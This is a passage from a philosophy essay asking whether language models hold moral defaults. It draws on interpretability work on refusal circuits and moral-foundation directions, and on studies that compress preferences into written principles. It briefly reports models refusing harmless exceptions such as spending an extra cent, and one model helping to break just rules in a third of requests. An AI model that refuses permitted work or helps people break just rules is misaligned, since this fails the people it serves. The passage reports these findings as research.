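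Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply to some of this pessimism. They asked models to list what a good answer to each of a set of dilemmas should consider, as philosophers had already done. The lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, although the same models' ordinary answers scored only about 70%. So a model may recognise a consideration that it leaves out of its answer. However, Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2%, which suggests that the task is too easy to reveal much about moral skill, and a model can list honesty as a consideration without knowing when honesty stops mattering.

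### Do the models show the marks of a default?

The first mark of a default is that it doesn't merely follow frequency. Ordinary lies like Ann's can't test this, because people presumably condemn most of the lies a model reads about. Kirkpatrick and Sterken controlled for frequency by using invented words. A model can't have read how many zarpies live in the ocean, but it can be told that zarpies live in the ocean and that Sue is a zarpie. The answers to such questions had an average correlation of 0.95 with the answers about real kinds. This is good evidence that models can apply a default without having read about any instances of it. But Kirkpatrick and Sterken supplied the default in the question. The first mark is untested for moral defaults that a model has picked up in training, because none of these studies changed how often the training text condemns lies.

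The evidence for the second mark, that a default can be undercut as well as outweighed, is mixed. The 22 models behave as if moral considerations can outweigh one another. The only evidence for undercutting is that models gave more help with getting around rules imposed without authority, and that they paid attention to a rule's purpose. Neither result shows that models treat a feature such as lying as no longer counting against an act.

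The third mark, that exceptions depend on the normal case, is also untested. Based on Lance and Little's argument about Diplomacy, we could ask a model what the players would be giving up if nobody had any claim to honesty. It should answer "nothing", but it could have learned that answer from philosophers who discuss the example. Better evidence would require changing the model itself, by retraining it or intervening on its internal states.

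The fourth mark of a system with a default is that it handles exceptions it hasn't encountered before. Unmodified models have a poor record of doing this when they act. They refuse to spend the extra cent, and they refuse to help people evade rules that no one had the right to make. A system with a default must also reject bad excuses for breaking a rule. In the study by Pattison and colleagues, Grok 4 assisted with 58.0% of requests to break rules that didn't deserve obedience, the highest rate of any model, but it also assisted with 33.5% of requests to break just rules.

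A little training can bring a model's refusals closer to people's. DiSorbo and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o, each on 50 people's decisions about a single scenario and their explanations. The average gap between a copy's refusal rate and people's was 15.9 percentage points on the scenario it was trained on and 23.6 points on other scenarios, compared with 42.6 for the original model. Further checks ruled out that the copies had simply learned to refuse less. This counts in favour of the fourth mark, because 50 explanations about flour could hardly teach a model from scratch when to accept a torn shirt for return. The original model probably already encoded a good deal about reasonable exceptions, and the training led it to use that information in its decisions.

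That knowledge may still come from imitating how people talk about exceptions. Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this idea, that a model does whatever it expects people to do. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models cite similar values when they make a decision and when they are asked what is right, but their use of loyalty in particular differs between questions about what is right and questions about what people will do. Sauter and Schirmer also found that their 132 human participants responded most to personal ties and least to consequences, whereas most of the models responded most to consequences. A model could still be imitating written arguments, which may give consequences more attention than people do when they answer a survey.

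Nunes and colleagues tested for imitation by mentioning a time limit to models. People give more weight to a rule's purpose when they have only four seconds to answer, and more to its wording when they have to wait. Mentioning a time limit doesn't give a model any less time, so a model whose answers change in the same way may be imitating hurried people. The time limit didn't affect the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 changed their answers, but only partly as people do. In a later experiment with smaller, newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. Imitation therefore explains some of the behavior of some models, but not the main effects of wording and purpose, which also appeared in models that the time limit didn't affect.

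A model could also learn a default by imitation. Children learn about lying partly by copying adults, and we don't conclude that they have no default. A better test is whether the learner recognizes exceptions it hasn't been shown. Nunes and colleagues tested this with new cases written after their first four models had finished training, and the models again judged them much as people did. But the new cases were close variants of the old ones. For example, the story of Louis and his service dog wasn't in any model's training data, but the fact that restaurants let service dogs in must have been in all of it.

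## Is the default inside the network or only in its behaviour?

A language model might condemn Ann's lie about the car, excuse Carla's bluff, and give sensible verdicts however we vary the two cases, all without using any principle about lying. W. V. Quine raised this problem about the rules of grammar in 1970. Many sets of rules fit what a person says equally well, so if she can't state the rules herself, it is hard to see how we could tell which set guides her.

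Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, answers Quine with an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies. A network that completes sentences about tourist attractions may have memorised each sentence separately, or it may have one component that plays a part in every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which Davies calls a causal common factor. The two kinds of network could give identical answers, but they respond differently to tampering. In work that Budding discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then also described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the model had memorised its sentences one by one, only the edited sentence would have changed.

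For lying, the common factor would be a component that contributes to the model's verdicts on Ann's lie and other ordinary lies. Weakening it would make the model judge all of them less harshly. If the network holds a default that a game can undercut, the bluffing game should also reduce this component's contribution.

### Reading a state and changing it

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises the list layer by layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, trained to predict a fact about the text from these numbers. Its weights define a *direction*, a particular pattern of change across the list. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a first name or an apology. Researchers often find features by training a second network to rebuild the hidden states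 from a few patterns at a time. An *intervention* changes the hidden state while the model runs, for example by removing a feature, strengthening it, or copying activity from another text. If the output changes as expected, that is evidence that the model uses what the researchers changed.

Probes can succeed for uninteresting reasons. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a small model was about to refuse a question or make up an answer. The wording of a question, such as a recent year, can help predict the outcome, so Kazei also trained classifiers on the questions alone. The probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points for one model and 16.3 for another. For a third, the advantage was only 2.2 points, which was within the noise.

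Even a perfect probe may find something the model doesn't use as we would expect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. This direction makes words that begin a refusal less likely and pushes the model towards inventing an answer, although we might expect it to make the model decline.

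### A default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest known default in a language model is unrelated to morality. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him, but it answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

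Lindsey and colleagues found that the apology is largely a default, which a familiar name suppresses. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever the text is laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Other features, which respond to people and topics the model has information about, inhibit them. Jordan's name activates these "known answer" features, and Batkin's does not. A group of "unknown name" features, which any name seems to activate unless the model recognises it, also strengthens the "can't answer" response.

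Haiku behaves differently without the conversational layout. It continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable guess for a system that learned to predict text, since a sport probably comes next. Haiku's developers then trained it to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant, so the default of not answering presumably comes from this training.

Lindsey and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the "known answer" features while Haiku was running.

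| Question | Usual response | Change to the "known answer" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | An apology | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weakened | Sometimes a word that suggests uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | An apology | Strengthened | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper he did not write | Weakened | Eventually, a refusal |

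The Karpathy case shows how the circuit can cause a mistake. Karpathy is well known for his work on deep learning, so his name weakly activates the "known answer" features, which then suppress the refusal. But a model can recognise his name without being able to name one of his papers. The default is sensible here, but the condition that switches it off is faulty. Someone would make a similar mistake about lying if she excused every falsehood told at a card table, including Carla's lie about whether a player's car is blocking the road.

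This circuit has most of the marks of a default. People presumably ask Haiku mostly about things it has information on, so declining to answer is probably not its most frequent response. Jordan's name adds support for "Basketball" and also weakens the features that oppose answering, which is the counterpart of undercutting. In the Batkin case, by contrast, the "can't answer" features outweigh the features that favour naming a sport. The exception also depends on the default, because in this circuit the "known answer" features permit an answer by inhibiting the refusal, and would have nothing to inhibit without it. Finally, the features that Lindsey and colleagues identified using the question about Jordan's sport had the same effect on a question about Batson's papers, as we would expect of a causal common factor.

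Lindsey and colleagues describe most of the limits of this evidence themselves. They traced the circuit in a "replacement model", which approximates Haiku using 30 million features, leaves some of its activity unexplained, and doesn't explain how Haiku moves information from one word to another. The interventions on Haiku itself are therefore more important evidence. But these often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. So we have good evidence that this inhibition exists in Haiku, but we don't know how much of Haiku's caution it explains.

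### The opposite default

Other models that sometimes decline to answer seem to have the opposite arrangement. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before each model produced its first word, they calculated its strongest tendency to answer minus its strongest tendency to abstain. They then worked out how much each part of the model contributed to this difference.

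Support for answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, even when the model went on to abstain. Other components shifted the total towards abstention only after that, and often too weakly. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no answer. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened the components that favour abstention, these errors fell from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions. Even extreme strengthening didn't eliminate them.

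Removing the components that promote answering mostly made the model abstain less, not more. Those components apparently also help the model distinguish questions that have answers from questions that don't, so their role isn't simply to oppose abstaining.

Kazei's results on the small model Qwen3-1.7B also suggest that answering is the default. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and Kazei found no distinct feature for making things up, as we would expect if the model always attempts an answer unless something stops it. Pushing the model's hidden state in one direction made most of its made-up answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these responses became real refusals. Forcing the model to use the same opening word, without changing its hidden state, produced real refusals just as often. The direction therefore seems to control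 how the response begins, and a change in the first word isn't enough to show that an intervention has affected the model's underlying policy.

The comparison with Haiku is only rough, because the researchers used different methods and mostly different kinds of questions. But if both accounts are right, two chatbots could decline the same question even though one declines by default and the other answers by default, and we couldn't tell which was which from their refusals alone.

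### Moral categories inside models

Researchers have also found moral categories inside language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers 14 models, seven trained only to predict text and seven trained further to follow instructions. For each of five moral foundations, such as care or authority, the researchers averaged the models' hidden states over about 200 short scenarios. They then subtracted the average for scenarios about other foundations or breaches of social convention to get a direction for that foundation.

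The next test used Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all seven models that had learned only to predict text, all five directions separated the relevant posts from comparison posts better than chance, though sometimes only slightly. The moral categories must therefore come from ordinary text prediction. Later training strengthened care in one Llama model and weakened all five foundations in a Qwen model. The features most closely aligned with the foundations were in the middle layers of two Llama models, around layers 15 to 19, but in the last few layers of a large Qwen model.

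The researchers also added a foundation's direction to the hidden state. This changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about that foundation, roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. It also shifted their answers about general values and politics. So these directions affect the models' answers, which a probe alone could not show. But a model whose questionnaire answers give care more importance may still treat the exceptions to moral rules exactly as before. To find a default, we would need to know when a consideration stops counting, and the questionnaire doesn't measure that.

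A feature that looks moral may also turn out not to be. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* compares moral pairs of phrases, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, with pairs that involve prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting a tent before a trip and forgetting to. In each of 14 models, the researchers found ten attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words, that strongly affected the model's moral verdicts. These heads contributed about as much to the non-moral verdicts. Removing them reduced a typical model's preference for the better act by about 23% in the moral pairs and 28% in the others.

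The supposedly moral features did even worse, responding mainly to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for phrases about real moral matters. The models did contain information about which matters were moral, but removing it weakened their moral preferences by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. A network's default against lying might therefore be mostly in its general mechanisms for evaluating things, and researchers who looked only at features specific to morality could miss it. Dancy, who thinks moral reasons work like other reasons, might welcome this result.

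We know less about how moral considerations combine. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral foundations in three small models, then trained more for dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one dilemma, a nurse puts care before authority by giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. The directions for the two conflicting foundations usually contributed about equally to a dilemma's direction, but together accounted for only about 12% of it, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. This suggests that the models don't represent a dilemma just by combining its two foundations, since its direction would then be a mixture of theirs.

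Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the models represent the conflict without having resolved it. This would fit Ross's view that the losing duty still counts. But a probe can detect what a text is about, and a story about the nurse is about both care and authority whichever should win. Similarly, Carla's bluff is still about saying something false even if nothing counts against the bluff. The other 88% is also hard to interpret, since part of it is probably due to the dilemmas reading like stories when the other test sentences did not.

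None of these studies looked for a component that makes a model judge ordinary lies wrong and becomes less active in a bluffing game. Researchers could look for one with the methods used on Haiku. They would find features that contribute to the verdict on Ann's lie, check whether these are less active for Carla's bluff, and then strengthen them while the model judges the bluff. If the model then judged the bluff wrong, they could repeat the test with other lies and other games.

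### Are enablers and defeaters different in a circuit?

Haiku's circuit suggests a reply to McKeever and Ridge, who argue that an enabler is just the absence of a defeater. "On unless something inhibits it" and "off unless something enables it" may describe the same behaviour, but they can describe different mechanisms. With L for a lie, G for a bluffing game and h for how strongly the lie counts, as in the gated network, one network could compute

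g = G, h = max(0, L − g)

and another could compute

e = 1 − G, h = max(0, L + e − 1)

In the first network, the unit g is active when there is a game, and it inhibits h. In the second, the unit e is active when there is no game, and h needs input from e before a lie can count. The two networks give the same output in every case. But suppose we silence g in the first network or e in the second by holding it at zero.

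| | Inhibited network | Enabled network |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's lie, nothing silenced | 1 | 1 |
| Carla's bluff, nothing silenced | 0 | 0 |
| Ann's lie, game unit silenced | 1 | 0 |
| Carla's bluff, game unit silenced | 1 | 0 |

Without its game unit, the inhibited network treats every lie as wrong, and the enabled network treats every lie as innocent. So a network has a default verdict that we can identify even when its normal behaviour doesn't reveal it. Knowing the default also lets us predict which mistakes the network will make if it fails to detect an exception.

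McKeever and Ridge could reply that this result depends on treating zero as the resting state. Researchers often replace a unit's activity with its average rather than zero, as they did with the ten attention heads. If 1% of the cases involve games, the average of g is 0.01 and the average of e is 0.99. Then h is 0.99 for both lies in both networks, and the difference disappears. We could also make the second network look like the first by describing e as "one minus the game signal". Answering McKeever and Ridge therefore requires a reason to choose zero. There is a fairly good one for features like those in Haiku, which are inactive on most texts, but a direction in a hidden state often has no natural zero.

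Haiku's default isn't unconditional either, because the "can't answer" features activate only in a conversation. But every question a user asks Haiku as a chatbot meets this condition, so the condition resembles the "global" enablers that McKeever and Ridge set aside. Haiku's refusal needs no further enabler for a particular question, so it comes close to satisfying their repaired definition of a default.

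Even so, the circuit doesn't refute their argument, because it shows what a network needs in order to treat a fact as a reason, and they were asking what a fact needs in order to be one. Honesty would matter just as much if a network were wired to treat lies as innocent unless the hearer is entitled to the truth. The circuit also doesn't answer Tsu's objection that the choice of privileged conditions is arbitrary. Examining a particular network may reveal which conditions it treats as normal, but training could have produced a different network with the same verdicts and the opposite default.

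We can still have good reasons to prefer one default to another. An unnecessary apology from Haiku usually does less harm than an invented fact, so it is probably better for a chatbot to decline unless it recognises the subject. But we can compare the harm from these two kinds of mistake without looking inside the network.

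## Would defaults in a network amount to a codification of ethics?

A language model computes every verdict about a lie from a fixed set of numbers. If its verdicts were reliably right, we might think those numbers codified ethics, though in a form nobody can read. Whether they would count as a codification depends on what we want a codification for.

We might want a codification of ethics to be only a *device*, a finite procedure that gives the right verdict on each case. We might also want an *explanation*, a set of principles that show why those verdicts are right. Guarini asks whether people could reason with the result. He calls a list of conditions *surveyable* if someone can use it as a premise in practical reasoning, which is impossible if the list is too long. Finally, we might want a *manual*, a text that someone with no moral sensitivity could follow to get the right answers.

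Debates about codification often fail to distinguish a device from a list that a person could survey. Thériault (2020), in *Particularism and Generalism Revisited*, asks whether principles can codify morality "in finite and manageable terms", and answers that they can't, although moral thought depends partly on principles. A device only has to be finite, whereas a surveyable list also has to be manageable. A neural network meets the first requirement but not the second.

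| | Device | Explanation | Surveyable list | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network's weights | Yes, for the network's own verdicts | No | No | Yes, for the same verdicts |
| Ross's duties | No, because weighing them takes judgement | Yes, if Ross is right | Yes | No |
| Defeasible generalizations | No, because they don't list their exceptions | Disputed | Yes, but without the exceptions | No |

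The weights do well where Ross's duties do badly, and vice versa. Guarini's network has only 792 weights, so a patient clerk who knew nothing about morality could use them as a manual and work out the network's verdicts by hand. But a language model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word, which would take the clerk about 500 years at one operation a second.

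The clerk would need some help to use Guarini's network, because its inputs are ready-made phrases such as "imposed burden". A language model accepts an ordinary description of the case, but someone still has to choose which facts to include.

The weights explain why the network outputs "wrong" for Ann's lie, which is different from explaining why her lie is wrong. Leibowitz (2014) makes a similar distinction about people in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*. The state of Jim's brain may explain his distress, but it doesn't explain how John knows about it. John knows because he noticed that Jim was restless. Similarly, we could fully understand how a network reaches its verdict on Ann without learning why her lie was wrong.

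### Thirty features

Suppose that exactly 30 yes-or-no features can affect whether an act is wrong, such as whether it is a lie and whether it saves a life. These features can combine in 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) ways. A table with a verdict for every combination would settle whether any act is wrong, but reading it at one entry a second would take 34 years.

If each feature always counts in the same direction and by the same amount, we can replace the table with 30 weights, one for each feature. To let features affect one another, we can add a weight for each of the 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs.

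Undercutting requires pairs. As before, let L stand for a lie, G for a move in a bluffing game, and S for saving a life. We can rewrite the gated network, in which the game undercuts the lie, as

output = 2L − 2LG − 3S

where LG is 1 if the act is both a lie and a move in the game, and 0 otherwise. The pair's weight of −2 cancels what the lie contributes. But if someone forced the other players to join at gunpoint, the lie should count again. Let F be 1 in that case. We then have to add 2LGF, which is a weight for a group of three features.

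| What we write down | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| A weight for each feature | 30 |
| The same, and a weight for each pair | 465 |
| The same, and a weight for each group of three | 4,525 |
| A weight for every group of any size | About 1.07 billion |

If every group has its own weight, we need as many numbers as the table of verdicts has entries. So if exceptions had exceptions of their own without end, a list of weights would be no shorter than the table. It would be much shorter if most groups have a weight of zero, and most presumably do. For example, the colour of a promiser's coat doesn't affect whether a promise binds him, whatever else is true.

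Guarini thinks some kinds of complexity matter more than others. "Killing counts against an act" gives only a direction, so it can still be a standard even if nobody could list everything that makes a killing somewhat better or worse. It can't be one if nobody could survey all the things that stop killing from counting at all, because we would then know only that killing sometimes counts against an act and sometimes doesn't. There might still be a true *principle* about when it counts, but Guarini would not call it a *standard*, because nobody could reason with it.

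The length of a code also depends on the notation. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, prove a result about rules that combine the votes of several principles. Suppose we have 29 principles and each favours one of two options. The rule "Choose the option that most of them favour" is a short sentence, but a flowchart that checks one principle at a time needs at least 2¹⁴ (16,384) endpoints to carry it out exactly. A flowchart for "Follow the most important principle that applies" needs only 59. Anyone who denies that ethics has a short code should therefore specify the notation.

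The features inside real networks seem to be too numerous for a person to survey, whatever notation we use. *Reward models* are networks that score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes the features that researchers extracted from such a model, including one that responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. There were too many features to interpret by hand, so the researchers had GPT-4o describe them, and that was without considering how the features interact. Rewriting a network's weights as weighted defaults doesn't help, since that gives us one default for every connection.

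### The argument from practical wisdom

In *Principled Ethics* (2006), McKeever and Ridge argue in two stages that morality has a manageable code, and they take our ability to make good moral judgements as evidence for it.

Leibowitz (2008), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, reconstructs the first stage. If you know that Ann did wrong, your verdict must rest on a limited number of facts, because you can take in only so many. We can turn these facts into the principle that any act with these features is wrong, provided that nothing about the situation stops them from counting and there are no other reasons for or against the act. This principle has no exceptions, but it is hedged, because it doesn't list what could stop the features from counting.

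The next stage removes the hedge. McKeever and Ridge imagine Wanda, a person of practical wisdom who visits a completely alien culture. Once she knows all the non-moral facts about it, she should be able to tell which of its practices are wrong. They think she can do this only because she already knows every kind of fact that can be a reason, an enabler or a defeater, and how these interact. In effect, she works through a mental checklist. If so, the list must be finite and fairly short, and it could replace the hedge. The argument doesn't assume atomism, since the list can include whatever makes a reason lapse or reverse. Its conclusion is stronger than Jackson, Pettit and Smith's conclusion that moral learning requires a pattern, since a pattern could be far too complicated for anyone to state.

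Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, objects to both stages. Someone who has seen a hundred white swans may be justified in concluding that all swans are white, and it is doubtful that this justification requires a true principle, even a hedged one, about what we can infer about the rest from a hundred swans. If it doesn't, McKeever and Ridge need to explain why justified conclusions from limited evidence would require such a principle in ethics.

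Schroeder objects to the next stage by pointing out that McKeever and Ridge don't expect reasons for *belief* to form a short list. A muddy boot can be evidence that the butler is lying, but it may stop being evidence once we learn that the gardener borrowed the butler's boots. McKeever and Ridge accept that almost anything can be evidence for something and that almost anything can undermine it, yet people still know a great deal. So knowledge in general doesn't require a manageable list of reasons and defeaters, and we need some argument that moral knowledge does. Schroeder also denies that believing in moral knowledge requires believing in someone like Wanda. We can know that Ann did wrong without being able to judge every possible case.

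Leibowitz doubts that the checklist describes how anyone makes moral judgements. Most of us don't know every fact that could matter morally, but we still know that some acts are wrong, so we must have come to know this in another way. Similarly, you can know that it is dangerous to stand on a wobbly chair without learning everything that can make an act dangerous or safe. The simplest explanation of Wanda's wisdom is that she makes moral judgements the same way the rest of us do, but does it better.

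Leibowitz proposes instead that practical wisdom is a skill. An experienced off-road motorcyclist can handle terrain somewhat different from where she learned, and she adapts faster than a beginner to terrain that is very different. We don't infer that she has a list of every surface a motorcycle could meet. Leibowitz then imagines Wendy, who is as good as Wanda in familiar and fairly familiar surroundings but can't form any moral judgement about a radically alien culture. It would be harsh to say that Wendy has no practical wisdom, and if she has it, practical wisdom doesn't require the complete list.

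He also asks what it means for Wanda to have all the non-moral facts. If a supercomputer told her the position and properties of every particle in the alien world, she probably couldn't tell from this who was being cruel to whom.

McKeever and Ridge might say that the checklist only reconstructs what a wise person does, perhaps unconsciously. But they also say that she can articulate its items, which requires much more than an unconscious process. Leibowitz adds that a checklist can't explain her knowledge unless she uses something like it.

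Neural networks are a further reason to doubt that reliable judgement requires a manageable list. A language model can judge many new cases much as people do, although neither the model nor its developers could write down everything that affects its verdicts. McKeever and Ridge could fairly reply that models have a poor record with unfamiliar exceptions, which are the cases for which Wanda needs her list. But their success with less exotic cases shows that a system can have roughly Wendy's abilities without a list that anyone can state.

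A weaker version of the argument succeeds. A wise person's brain is finite, so given what she has learned so far, there is a finite device that yields the right verdict in every case she would get right. Particularists can accept this. It doesn't follow that some finite device gets *every* case right, and a fixed device, unlike a wise person, doesn't keep learning from new cases.

### True generalizations that aren't principles

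Particularists can accept such a device because they have long accepted something more complete. Philosophers generally agree that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, which they call the *supervenience* of the moral on the non-moral. It follows that if we describe Ann's lie and the world around it in full detail, every act that fits the description is wrong. A generalization like this for every possible act would give us a supervenience function, which assigns the correct verdict to each act.

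The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides agree not to count supervenience functions as moral principles, because these functions include a great deal of irrelevant information, consist of a vast number of alternatives joined by "or", and don't explain anything. Our table for 30 features has the same faults on a smaller scale. It marks Ann's combination of features as wrong, but doesn't show which of the 30 made it wrong.

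Other exceptionless statements that explain nothing are easy to construct. Leibowitz gives the example that an act is right if and only if it belongs to the set of all right acts. A list of exceptions can explain almost as little. Whenever a particularist finds a counterexample to "lying is wrong", the generalist can add it to the list, perhaps until nobody can find any more. The resulting rule would have no exceptions, but if we had added each item only because the last version failed, we couldn't learn from the rule what the items have in common.

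Leibowitz compares the search for moral principles to the search for Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers looked for because Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws. Einstein's theory later explained the orbit without Vulcan. It didn't prove that no such planet could exist, but astronomers no longer had a reason to look for one. Similarly, if particularists can explain why acts are right or wrong without exceptionless principles, they don't have to prove that no such principles exist.

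A trained network is better than a supervenience function in one respect, because it can't store a verdict for every case and so must be using some pattern when it classifies new cases correctly. But the pattern could be the wrong one. A network that reacts only to the word "lie" would miss a case where someone misleads a buyer by telling her only part of the truth.

If a network held defaults, we could describe its pattern of verdicts more briefly. Suppose researchers found one component that responds to lies and pushes the verdict towards "wrong", and a handful of others that inhibit it in cases such as games and plays. They could describe these as a default and its defeaters, and the description would be short enough to survey as long as there were few inhibitors. Schroeder suggests that ethics might have this structure too. Ross held that some features are prima facie duties in their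 own right. Schroeder's "default generalism" holds instead that some features are *defaults* in their own right, and that general principles, like those in Horty's logic, explain when each one gives us a reason. On that view, a list of the correct defaults would explain as well as summarise. But we would need moral argument as well as knowledge of the network to show that its defaults were the correct ones.

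### Is the skill codified or only reproduced?

Lance and Little would expect any such list to be incomplete, since they think it takes skill to recognise privileged conditions. As Thériault reports, Little wrote in 2000 that the target of particularism is "not generalization, but codification". Thériault also reports Dancy's complaint that Lance and Little's generalizations fail us when we most need them, because they don't specify which cases are exceptional or why.

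Skilled people don't consult rules, but the skill itself may still follow principles that they grasp without being able to state. Similarly, a fluent speaker can just hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, though rules of grammar may explain why it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers have argued at length about whether knowing *how* to do something is a kind of knowing *that* something is so, but that the literature on particularism has made little use of that debate.

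If a network learned to recognise privileged conditions as well as Lance and Little do, the skill would exist as a file of numbers, and any copy of the file would give the same verdicts. Whatever produces those verdicts must be in the file, but someone could copy it without knowing how it produces them. The file would codify the skill in the sense of a device, and even of a manual, but having it would not show anyone what makes conditions privileged.

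Guarini distinguishes between implicit and explicit standards. He thinks his network's weights contain contributory standards *implicitly*. Another system, or a person, could try to make these standards *explicit* by extracting and stating them. The attempt might fail, and we could be surprised to find that the standards we state don't match the way we classify cases. On this view, training reproduces a skill, and codifying that skill in a form people can use is a separate task.

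McDowell's doubt about following a written code to the letter also applies to freezing a network's weights and accepting all its verdicts. If the network classifies something innocent as wrong, we can retrain it, but only because someone could see the mistake. If McDowell is right, every retrained version will also need correction.

None of this makes the network's verdicts right. If Guarini had reversed his labels for cases of killing to escape an imposed burden, training might have produced an equally finite network with the opposite view of abortion. Tests of language models have mostly compared the models' verdicts with people's, or their lists of considerations with philosophers'. Agreement with people is some evidence that a verdict is right in easy cases like Ann's, but weak evidence where people disagree or where most of them may be wrong. So a network could codify popular opinion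 about lying very accurately without codifying the ethics of lying.

### Compressing judgements into written principles

If a network's weights are too numerous to read, researchers can try to replace them with a short list of principles in plain English. The attempts so far deal with which of two chatbot answers people prefer, so they are more informative about the method than about morality.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses *constitutional AI*, a training method in which a language model judges answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. The reversed method looks for the list of at most n principles that best enables a model to reproduce judgements people have already made. A language model receives pairs of answers, each marked with the one a person preferred, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such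 as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The model then tests each principle on the data, and the principles that predict the most choices go into the constitution.

One test used 648 pairs, each judged by four people. The researchers drew up constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o's choices matched people's preferences about as often with a constitution as without one. This isn't surprising, because developers already train such models on similar preferences.

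The harder test was to reverse every preference, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, where guessing would give 50%. When Findeis and colleagues used all 648 pairs, half to draw up the constitution and half to test it, the figures were 34% and 61%. So a written list of principles can carry information about a set of judgements, even perverse ones, which means that success at compressing judgements is no evidence that they are good.

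A very short list of principles can capture something about an individual. Findeis and colleagues drew up three principles for each of two people, based on only 9 choices by one and 12 by the other. Each list helped a model predict that person's choices but not the other's. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, so this shows that the lists summarised those choices, not that they would predict new ones.

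Clifford and colleagues tested lists of 30 principles more widely, using three sets of preferences and six arrangements of language models. A model that read the list recovered 64.5% of choices it had not seen. Combining the same principles by majority vote instead recovered 60.7%, and the two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. So the list doesn't determine the verdicts by itself, any more than Ross's list of duties does.

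This also means we can't credit a list with everything a model achieves when using it. The model may ignore a bad principle, guess what a vague one means, or add considerations that aren't on the list. Clifford and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones using examples of their failures. With the improved lists, majority voting recovered 64.6% of choices and the model recovered 65.5%, and the two agreed on 78.4% of pairs. The gain in recovered choices was small, but the improved lists left less for the model to fill in.

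Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed about 81% of the time, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. A principle that readers apply differently can't serve as a manual, even if it is short and clearly written. Findeis and colleagues mention the option of fitting a numerical weight to each principle, as an earlier study did with 13 fixed features. The weights would replace a model's judgement about how to combine the principles, but someone would still have to decide when each principle applies.

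The lists may also misdescribe people's reasons. One principle in the tests was to prefer the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It predicted 57% of the choices it applied to in one large set of preferences and 58% in another. People may have wanted more detail, which longer answers tend to have, and probably nobody was trying to choose answers that were too long. Findeis and colleagues stress that a list can fit people's choices without having guided them, and that quite different lists may fit equally well.

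About a third of the choices remain unexplained even with 30 principles. Some may depend on features of the answers that no short list covers, and a longer list would recover some of these. Others may follow no principle, because the researchers settled ties at random in the set that four people had judged. No list could reliably recover those choices, and we can't tell from the studies how many of each kind there are.
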